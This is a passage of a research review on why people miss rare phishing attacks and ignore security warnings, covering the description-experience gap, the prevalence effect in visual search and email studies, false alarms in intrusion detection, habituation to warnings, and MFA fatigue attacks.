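Barron and Ursino tried to remove this difference. They gave 121 students from the Boston area a choice between two gambles that each student had earlier valued about equally. The riskier one offered a small chance of a large prize. Some students read the odds. The others emptied two virtual boxes of 100 balls, one ball at a time, so they saw every outcome exactly once, and most kept a written tally. Students who read the odds chose the riskier gamble 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the balls. The second group gave the rare prize less weight even though they had complete information.

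Barron and Ursino also reanalyzed six problems from Barron and Erev's original data without the participants who had seen the rare outcome much more or much less often than expected, about half of the total. In four problems the results didn't change significantly, and in the other two most people still chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was.

Wulff and colleagues' meta-analysis covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, all from experiments in which participants sampled freely before choosing. People chose differently when they learned the odds from experience than when they read a description of them, and small, unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of this gap. But some of the gap remained when there was almost no sampling error, and there were signs that people also weigh probabilities differently after experience when they choose between a risky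 option and a safe one.

The gap is also usually smaller than the early results suggest. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, reading the odds instead of sampling changed the share of students choosing an option by an average of 36 percentage points. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) report that the average in the meta-analysis is 9.7 points, that the results vary greatly, and that the gap is reversed in some studies.

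To separate the possible causes, Cubitt and colleagues gave 198 people in Nottingham gambles based on virtual decks of 40 cards. One group read the odds. Another turned over every card, knew this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen when they chose. Other groups had no record, or did not know they had seen the whole deck, or saw only 18 cards.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Of the causes Cubitt and colleagues tested one at a time, seeing too few of the rare cards was the only one that had a statistically significant effect on this measure. With about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed smaller effects.

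They then estimated how much weight people gave each probability. The figures below are for a 2.5% chance of winning £16, where one card in the deck wins.

| How people learned the odds | Median weight given to the 2.5% chance |
|---|---|
| Read them | 9.6% |
| Saw the whole deck, with a record | 4.1% |
| Saw the whole deck, without a record | 1.9% |
| Saw some of the deck, with too few rare cards | 1.2% |

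People who had seen the whole deck and had a record of it overweighted the rare card, though less than people who were told the odds. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that people generally overweight rare events even after experience, and that unrepresentative samples hide this. People who saw the deck without a record differed by a statistically significant amount from those who read the odds, so forgetting probably plays some part as well.

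Barron and Ursino's experiment suggests that sampling doesn't explain everything, but missing information still seems to be the main cause. It should be an even bigger problem in an inbox than in the laboratory. Cubitt and colleagues' participants who saw too few rare cards had still turned over 18 cards from a deck of 40, while an office worker can easily read several hundred emails without meeting an attack, and so may have no experience of attacks to underweight. But someone who knows of several attacks on colleagues would probably skip checks only if those cases didn't come to mind at the right moment.

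The kind of feedback matters too. The meta-analysis covers experiments in which people could look at outcomes without gaining or losing anything before making one choice. A worker learns while making real decisions, which is closer to Barron and Erev's experiment, where people saw only the result of the button they pressed. But those participants always saw the result immediately, and many victims of phishing don't.

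### What happens with real emails

Two phishing tasks provide more direct evidence. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience* (Cranford, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used both to test a model of memory. In one, the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, 97 people rated 160 emails, half of them phishing, from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). According to the Psychonomic Society's *Were you phished?*, the test's designers modelled each rating using factors including the person's general readiness to be suspicious and how suspicious the email itself was. They also found a sequential effect, in which a high rating for one email tended to raise the rating of the next, and a low rating tended to lower it.

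This fits the idea that one safe-looking email makes the next look safer. But the participants did not find out whether their ratings were right, so they can't have learned from seeing that a trusted email did no harm. Instead, one judgement seems to influence the next, which could add to the effect of a long safe run.

Cranford and colleagues' model classifies a new email by comparing it with emails in memory. The more active a memory is, the more it influences the answer:

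activation = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d)) + M × similarity + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth occasion on which that memory was formed or used, and d controls how fast memories fade. Similarity measures how closely the old email's sender, subject, text and links match those of the new one, and M sets how much similarity counts. The noise term adds randomness. At the usual setting of d = 0.5, an occasion 100 minutes ago contributes a tenth as much to the sum as one a minute ago. Each harmless email adds a memory that favours trust, particularly if the next attack resembles that email.

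In the other task, 298 participants practised on batches of emails containing different shares of phishing. The model closely matched how their hits and false alarms changed after practice. It also reproduced the average ratings in the suspicion test and much of the variation between people.

To get these results, however, Cranford and colleagues had to make two adjustments that don't fit the trusting worker well. One was to set d to zero, so that old memories counted as much as new ones, because otherwise the model classified too many emails as harmless. They reasoned that people come to the experiment with years of memories of email, and that those memories have stopped fading. But without fading, the model doesn't favor recent emails, so its success isn't evidence that recency matters.

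Cranford and colleagues also had to start the model with as many phishing emails in memory as harmless ones for the training exercise, and to add extra phishing emails for the suspicion test. With a larger share of harmless emails, as in a real inbox, the model predicted too much trust. They suggest that phishing emails may be more memorable because they stir up emotion, or that participants expected some in an experiment. If expectation is the reason, the participants were more alert than they would be at work.

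Both tasks show that earlier emails and judgements affect how people see the next email, but neither involved a real risk or an attack rate close to one in a thousand emails. The naive sampler's prediction that an office worker would check about one email in 200 comes from experiments with buttons and points. In those experiments, the rare outcome was usually at least 25 times as common as an attack in that worker's inbox.

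## Do people miss more attacks when attacks are rare?

A worker who does look at an email may still fail to recognise an attack. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of failure by asking people to search hundreds of images for a target, varying how many images contain one, and counting the misses. People usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

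### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) wanted to understand jobs such as airport baggage screening. They asked volunteers to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, which look a little like X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

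In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a follow-up in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. The weapons were the same in both conditions, so the rare ones were no harder to see.

Wolfe and colleagues also tested radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload at a rate of one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Another group of radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because a special session differs from a day in the clinic in other ways too. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists also found no significant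 effect of prevalence on their accuracy. The hospital study is still valuable because it measured experts doing their ordinary work.

The rarity of a particular kind of target may also matter. Mitroff and Biggs analysed about 200 million searches from a mobile game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to spot. But if the pattern also holds for email, someone who often sees fake delivery notices could still miss their first fake invoice with a phone number to call.

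### How rarity could cause misses

There are several ways in which rarity could make people miss more, and they should affect the results differently.

| Explanation | False alarms | Time spent on images without a target |
|---|---|---|
| People demand more evidence before saying "target" (a stricter criterion) | Fewer | No particular change |
| People stop searching sooner | Much the same, or slightly fewer | Shorter |
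| People become worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity) | More, unless the criterion also becomes stricter | No particular change |
| People see the target but press "no target" out of habit | Much the same | Shorter |

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) shows how to apply this. Twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. Each searched 200 images at a prevalence of 50%, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The table gives average results for the ten who had to stick with their first answer. The last three columns are calculated from those averages.

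| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Criterion that would minimise errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Here c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two humps described earlier, and a higher number means a stricter criterion:

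c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

If α is the share of images with a tool, a person makes the fewest errors by setting c at

ln[(1 − α) ÷ α] ÷ d′

As tools become rarer, sensitivity hardly changes, but the criterion gets steadily stricter. A person trying to minimise errors should make much of this shift. But at every prevalence, the participants' criterion was stricter than the one that would minimise errors, even though Fleck and Mitroff had told them it was imperative not to miss a tool. The calculated values are rough, because at the lowest prevalence the ten participants raised only about six false alarms in 9,800 images without a tool.

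In Fleck and Mitroff's study, the other ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before these corrections, they missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools. After them, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and prevalence had no significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the tool but pressed the wrong key too quickly, out of habit.

This explanation has not held up well. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that neither they nor another team could eliminate the effect by allowing corrections, and that Mitroff himself later published a study in which the effect appeared. In their own experiment, 141 students searched for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 56% when half the displays contained a T, and 40% when a tenth did. Students who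 searched longer before answering "absent" did much better at the lower prevalence (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests that many of the others gave up too early. Eye-movement studies also suggest this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

A person can apply a stricter criterion and also search for less time. Stopping early may also make them appear less sensitive, because they miss any targets they haven't reached, however good their eyesight is.

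The effect can reverse when people get no feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people coloured dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without announcing it. Participants became less willing to call a dot blue when they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more willing when they got no feedback. Sensitivity stayed roughly the same in both cases. The pattern was clear in the results from 51 people, and a second experiment with shapes mostly reproduced it, except that people who had just done the task with feedback kept their stricter criterion when the feedback stopped.

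Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often, assume they have become too strict, and compensate by saying "yes" more. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, but their participants still missed more tools when tools were rare, perhaps because they were told before every 200 images how common tools would be. The miss rate may therefore depend a great deal on how common people think targets are.

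Office workers hear mostly about their false alarms, which should raise their criterion, as full feedback did in the experiment with dots. This is a guess, because nobody in that experiment received such one-sided feedback.

### Experiments with email

Many older studies of rare signals showed each signal only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport X-rays and medical scans stay on the screen until the person moves on. Emails do too, so a worker who misses an attack could usually have looked for longer.

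*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the prevalence effect in a simulation of clerical email work. Each participant handled 300 emails, many containing sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. According to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, the 33 participants were all students, each was assigned one attack rate, and the attacks carried malicious attachments.

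Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell logarithmically, dropping by the same amount each time the attack rate fell by the same factor. If this pattern continued, going from 1% to one attack in a thousand emails would reduce accuracy by about three quarters as much as going from 20% to 1% did. But three attack rates are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and it must eventually flatten because accuracy can't fall below zero.

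The experiment's biggest weakness is that each student in the 1% condition met only three attacks (1% of 300). The table shows how precisely each condition could measure the share of attacks that succeeded, assuming that Sawyer and Hancock divided the 33 students equally and that the true share was a half.

| Attack rate | Attacks per student | Attacks across 11 students | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
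| 1% | 3 | 33 | ±17 percentage points |
| 5% | 15 | 165 | ±8 percentage points |
| 20% | 60 | 660 | ±4 percentage points |

The real margins of error are probably wider, because the calculation treats every attack as a separate piece of evidence, while a student who falls for one attack is likely to fall for others. Individual scores mean very little at the 1% rate, where each student saw only three attacks. A student who would catch 70% of attacks in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of catching all three. The scores also depend a lot on which three emails were used.

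A difference has to be large to be statistically significant in such a small experiment. The significant result is some evidence of a real effect, but significant results from small experiments also tend to overestimate the effect's size. For comparison, each of Fleck and Mitroff's participants encountered 20 tools at the lowest prevalence.

In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) asked people to classify emails as legitimate or not, and varied both the number of emails and the share that were phishing. *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, a later experiment with high school students, summarises their method. In the experiment on prevalence, 54 people each judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. Two other experiments, with 75 and 72 people, tested the effect of having more emails to judge. In the larger one, participants had an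 hour to judge 100, 200 or 300 emails.

Participants were less sensitive to phishing when it was rare, whereas in the visual searches rarity mainly changed the criterion. This may be because people spent less time on each email once they noticed that nearly all were genuine, and so missed warning signs they could otherwise have recognised, much like someone who stops searching an image too soon.

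But Sarno and Neider's participants did badly in every condition. They detected phishing at close to chance, yet they were overconfident and didn't find the task particularly difficult. Rarity could not have reduced their sensitivity much, because they could barely tell phishing from genuine email to begin with. Their poor performance also suggests that rarity is a secondary problem for many users, since making attacks more common would not help much if people couldn't recognise them anyway.

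In a master's thesis at San José State University, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the earlier findings with real emails, and with more of them than earlier researchers had used. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant saw. The four groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, criterion or the share of attacks they missed.

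This result is evidence against a large, reliable effect, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. Suppose people catch 80% of attacks when they are common and 60% when they are rare, which would be a serious decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting that decline, an experiment would need about 80 attacks in each condition. At three attacks per person, the rare condition alone would need 27 people, and more if some people are consistently better at catching attacks than others. Wei also notes that the thesis did not account for participants' fluency in English, which could have increased the differences within each group.

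The materials may also explain some of the disagreement. Wei used real emails, which vary in how convincing they are, so the results should apply more widely than results from a few invented ones. That variety also makes scores noisier, particularly for participants who see only a few attacks. Wei's participants may also have stayed alert even when phishing was rare because their task was to identify it, while Sawyer and Hancock's participants had clerical work to do.

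Low attack rates also make sensitivity harder to measure. The formula for d′ gives no finite value when a person catches every attack or none, so researchers have to adjust such scores. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of attacks. Catching 60 out of 60 then counts as 99%, while catching three out of three counts as 87.5%, so the person who met fewer attacks seems less sensitive despite a perfect record. This affects Sarno and Neider's results less, because people who perform near chance seldom catch or miss every attack.

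Two email studies found some form of the prevalence effect and the replication did not, so the email experiments make the effect plausible but don't show how large it is. The visual search experiments are much stronger evidence that people can miss more targets when targets are rare.

### The prevalence paradox

If the effect is real, a security filter that stops more attacks also leads people to catch a smaller share of those that get through, because attacks become rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox".

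Better filters don't necessarily make people less safe, because the number of successful attacks depends on how many reach people as well as on what share they miss. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of the tools when 1% of images contained one, and 7% when 50% did. In every 1,000 images, they therefore missed three of 10 tools at the lower prevalence and 35 of 500 at the higher one.

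The same calculation works for email. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a small company's staff in a year, and the staff catch 80% of them. The company then considers a better filter.

| Filter | Attacks that reach staff | Share that staff catch | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Removes 90% of these attacks | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Removes 90%, and staff stop catching any | 100 | 0% | 100 |
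| Removes half of these attacks | 500 | 50% | 250 |

With the filter that removes 90% of attacks, staff go from missing one in five of the attacks that reach them to missing half, but successful attacks still fall by three quarters. Even if staff caught no attacks at all, successful attacks would fall by half.

More generally, a new filter reduces the number of successful attacks if it cuts the number of attacks reaching staff by a larger factor than it raises their miss rate. A filter that removes a larger share of attacks than staff used to catch (more than 80% in the example) therefore helps even if staff miss every remaining attack.

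The last row shows how a better filter could backfire. The filter removes only half of the attacks, and staff become two and a half times as likely to miss each remaining one. For this to happen, people would have to be extremely sensitive to a modest change in the attack rate. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the share of tools that people missed roughly tripled when the tools became 25 times rarer.

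The table treats all attacks as equally damaging, but they aren't. A filter tends to stop crude attacks and let through the most convincing ones, so staff may catch a smaller share afterwards even if their vigilance hasn't changed. The attacks that get through may also do the most damage. If each successful attack did five times as much damage on average, the 50 in the second row would do more harm than the original 200. That still wouldn't be a reason to remove the filter, because the same dangerous attacks would presumably get through without it.

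Staff who catch fewer attacks also report fewer, so the security team can take longer to warn everyone else. The same trade-off applies to permission prompts, because a safer AI agent makes fewer harmful requests for a person to notice.

Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether an attacker could exploit the effect by keeping attacks rare. Each attack would be more likely to succeed, but the attacker would usually end up with fewer victims. Someone who sends 60 attacks and succeeds with 20% of them gets 12 victims, while someone who sends three gets at most three. Sending few attacks makes more sense for an attacker who needs only one victim or whose attacks take a long time to prepare. It might also suit an attacker who expects a failed attempt to put everyone on guard.

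### Sorting emails and reading them at work

Laboratory participants usually know that they are looking for attacks. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, people rated 40 emails after learning that some were phishing. The task in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver* contained 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones. People who read email for a living get no such warning, and they normally open an email to find out what a customer or colleague wants.

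Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to phish people in a laboratory. Asking people to look for attacks reminds them of a possibility they tend to forget at work. Even an attack rate of 1% is ten times the rate in the office worker's inbox. For these reasons, laboratory tests probably make people look more vigilant than they are.

But they don't necessarily understate the effect of prevalence, which is the difference between how well people detect attacks when attacks are common and when they are rare. If workers hardly check their email in either case, that difference could be smaller at work than in the laboratory, even though more attacks would succeed at work.

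Part of the problem is that recognising an attack and acting on it are separate decisions. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis tested them separately in *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, asking people to decide in one task whether an email was phishing and in another what to do with it. A person might be unsure whether an email is genuine but leave the link alone, or suspect something and click out of curiosity.

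An attack can also succeed without the reader ever judging whether it is genuine. *Many phish in the 𝒞* argues that a phishing email can get people to handle it automatically by looking like part of their normal work, for example by using the names of a boss or colleagues. A sorting task interrupts this automatic handling because people have to judge every email.

Field studies avoid some of these problems. *Phishing in the Wild* sent 153 employees of a national laboratory one of four phishing emails during working hours, without warning them. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated phishing campaign with more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. At least three-quarters did neither. Some of them may have recognised the attack and deleted the email, while others may have ignored it or never seen it. A laboratory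 task would have forced all of them to call the email either phishing or genuine.

Neither field study compared different attack rates, so they can't show whether rarity makes workers miss more attacks. The hospital study suggests how researchers could find out. They could send harmless imitation attacks to randomly chosen groups of employees at different rates for several months, then send everyone the same set of test emails. Employees would be doing their ordinary jobs, and a large company could provide enough test emails to measure the miss rate precisely, even in the group that had received very few attacks.

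## Why do people stop heeding security warnings?

Software can warn people when an email, website or download looks dangerous, which could make up for some of the inattention described so far. But when attacks are rare, even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms, and people who see enough of them may start to ignore real warnings too.

### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson introduces the problem with a test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, but most positive results are false, as with the HIV test described earlier.

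Suppose a security detector examines a million events, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 99 of them, but it also raises false alarms for 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, or 9,999 in total. Only about one alarm in 102 is real.

| Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1.0% |
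| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 199 | 50% |

When attacks are rare, catching every one barely raises the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms raises it a lot. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the attack rate.

Axelsson's main example is a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even software that detected every attack record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

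People who investigate the alarms learn this from experience. With the first detector in the table, someone who investigates 50 alarms has a 61% chance of finding no attack. Axelsson expected such results to "teach" security staff to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. Intruders can take advantage of this. Axelsson cites advice from a 1948 work to break into a building during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

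However, ignoring every alarm goes too far, because an alarm from this detector raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102. Even a small chance of a damaging attack can justify a short check, as with the mismatched sender's address.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. In 2022 Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic published a study of analysts in security operations centres, the teams that investigate an organisation's alarms. The analysts complained of very high rates of false alarms. In many cases, though, the software had correctly spotted the behaviour it was designed to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning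 the company's own network. Checking such alarms is tedious, and the researchers warned that it can lead to burnout and desensitisation. The study relied on what analysts told the researchers, so it doesn't show how many real attacks they missed.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting times as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

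### Distrust and habituation

An analyst may dismiss an alarm after a glance because they have concluded from past alarms that this kind is usually false, and they may be correct. The analyst may instead have become habituated, and no longer properly see an alarm that looks like hundreds of earlier ones. Habituation comes from repetition alone, so it could happen even if every alarm were real.

Distrust and habituation have different remedies. People who distrust a warning should heed it again once they find it has become more accurate, and a new colour should make little difference to them. People who are habituated should respond to a new colour, or to the old warning after a break, even if the warning is no more accurate.

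### Measuring habituation

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

Members of the same group then ran a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In the first of its two experiments, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 40 security warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Each warning appeared four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other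 half appeared with a symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom.

People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced this number by about 0.31 for the fixed warnings and 0.20 for the varied ones. A night's break restored about 0.37 on average. Brain activity also recovered overnight at first, but not significantly on the fifth day.

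Participants in the scanner had nothing to accept or refuse, and nothing that followed a warning suggested whether it was true, so growing distrust probably doesn't explain the decline. But people may have looked less because they had already read and rated the same warnings, and looking less for that reason isn't a mistake.

The second experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Vance and colleagues had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to do one of four things, such as charging purchases to their credit card or selling their browsing data. Students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and about a third of these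 contained a forbidden request.

| | Rejected risky apps at the start | Rejected risky apps after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changed its appearance (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

Each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7% when the warnings were fixed and 1.2% when they varied. The odds of rejection were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, though this result was barely significant on a one-sided test. Varying the warnings did not increase this recovery.

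None of the apps did any harm, so the students may also have learned that the warnings were false. Vance and colleagues accept that this could have played a part, but point out that both groups had the same experience. Both groups rejected the same share of risky apps at the start, so the varied warnings were not simply more alarming. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence of habituation. The 11-point decline among students who saw varied warnings could have come from habituation or from learning that the warnings were false.

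### Warnings that look like ordinary messages

Habituation to one message can also carry over to another that looks similar. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notification about their score. At some point, most of them saw one of four imitation browser messages with security implications, and the rest saw a picture of a yellow duck. Half of all participants saw the message or the duck after the first picture, before any notifications, and the others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 notifications.

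One message asked to share the user's location and looked much like the score notification. About 25% of people accepted it if they saw it first, and about 46% if they saw it after 14 notifications. Acceptance of a fairly similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose from about 25% to 39%, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

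Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because people dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. But the four messages differed in content as well as appearance, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. A newer paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), also reports the effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It suggests that people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen, even if they can consciously tell it apart from a routine notification.

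This makes it harder to keep warnings rare. A browser may warn someone only twice a year, but they will have clicked "OK" on many similar boxes in between. Vance and colleagues cite a study of about 40,000 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day.

### Browser warnings

In laboratory studies in the 2000s, usually more than half of participants clicked through browser warnings, and many experts concluded that warnings were useless. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this against 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing. The table shows how often people continued to the website despite the warning.

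| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

An SSL warning appears when there is a problem with a website's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set up the certificate incorrectly or let it expire. Browsers usually can't tell which. The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, and people heeded them much more often. This suggests that accuracy matters, although the warnings also differed in design and in the danger they described.

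Chrome and Firefox users differed most in their response to SSL warnings, partly because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times. That person ignores one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, so its figures leave out some of the cases where people would have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers.

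Chrome users were also quickest to dismiss the most common kind of SSL warning. When the browser did not recognise the certificate's issuer, people went ahead 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which caused a third as many warnings, people went ahead 57% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. It could also be a reasonable judgement, because a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the same warning on every visit, and regular visitors may have good reason to trust it.

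Requiring more clicks to bypass a warning did not seem to deter people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to go ahead, and that further clicks seldom change their minds.

These figures are out of date because Google later changed the design and frequency of Chrome's warnings. It tested a near copy of Firefox's SSL warning in Chrome, which closed only part of the gap between the two browsers. Chrome also began saving users' decisions for a limited time.

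Google's researchers then investigated why there were so many false warnings. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) found that harmless problems were causing hundreds of millions of Chrome warnings a month. They studied a sample of more than 300 million errors and wrote rules to identify the most common causes automatically. These included wrong computer clocks, antivirus programs, school and office networks, and the login pages of public Wi-Fi. In slides for a talk, Felt recalls having imagined that errors came either from real attacks or from mistakes by website owners. Many of the causes the researchers found have a simple solution, and Chrome can now tell a user whose clock is wrong to correct it.

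### Warnings next to the link

Email programs often put phishing warnings in a banner at the top of the message, away from the suspicious link. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019) describes an online experiment with 701 people that tested warnings placed beside the link. Some appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the link. In the forced-attention version, the link in the email did not work, and readers had to click the address inside the warning to visit the site.

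People clicked on fewer phishing links when the warning was near the link than when it was in a banner. The warning worked best when it forced their attention by making them click on the address inside it. Additional clicks don't deter people in browsers, where they only repeat a decision, but this click makes readers look at the address, which is the best evidence of where the link leads. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last after months of false warnings, since people could learn to click on the address in the warning as automatically as they once clicked on the link.

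### Repeated login requests

Attackers can also create the repetition themselves. Many organisations protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which adds a step after the password, such as approving a login request on a phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can try to log in again and again, sending the real user a new request each time. This is called an MFA fatigue attack.

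Employees may approve several genuine login requests a day, and the attacker's requests look the same. Refusing one doesn't prevent the next, so a tired employee may approve one just to make the requests stop. The attacker may also pose as technical support and claim that approving the request will fix the problem.

The attacker needs only one mistake. Suppose an employee correctly refuses each request 98% of the time. If the chance of a mistake stays the same, an attacker who sends 50 requests has a 64% chance that the employee will approve at least one:

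1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

In reality, a flood of requests will make some people suspicious and wear others down.

Uber described an attack of this kind in September 2022. The attacker, who had probably bought a contractor's password from criminals, repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. The contractor refused the login requests at first but eventually accepted one, and the attacker got into several of the company's internal systems.

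A common defence is to show a number on the login screen that the user must type into their phone to approve the login. Someone who did not start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by reflex. An attacker can still call the user and try to persuade them to enter the number, but that is harder than getting one careless tap. Permission prompts from AI agents can become as routine as login requests, although these prompts come from software the person chose to use.

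### What keeps a warning informative

Felt's slides say that browsers should warn only during an attack, and that users should understand the warning and follow its advice. The first aim is the hardest to meet, because detectors inevitably make some errors. A stricter threshold for warning makes warnings rarer and more accurate but lets more attacks through. Software can avoid part of this trade-off by diagnosing harmless causes, as Chrome does with wrong clocks, and by blocking attacks when there is no doubt. That leaves warnings for uncertain cases, where the user may have information that the software lacks.

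A distinctive warning design also loses its value if ordinary notifications copy it, so software makers would have to reserve it for real danger. Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, but it doesn't make an inaccurate warning worth reading.

A warning's wording also has to be believable. In *User Perceptions of Phishing Consequence Severity and Likelihood*, Foster, Jones and colleagues (2021) asked 914 psychology students to rate the severity and likelihood of nine consequences of phishing from 1 to 7. On average, the students rated the severity of losing control of a financial account at 6.7, but that of clicking a phishing link at only 3.9. They rated every consequence as fairly unlikely, with averages between 2.6 and 3.2. Foster and colleagues recommend that warnings describe what the attacker could do next, because people may distrust a message that treats the click itself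 as a disaster. They also suggest leaving out how likely the harm is. They did not test whether warnings written this way work better.

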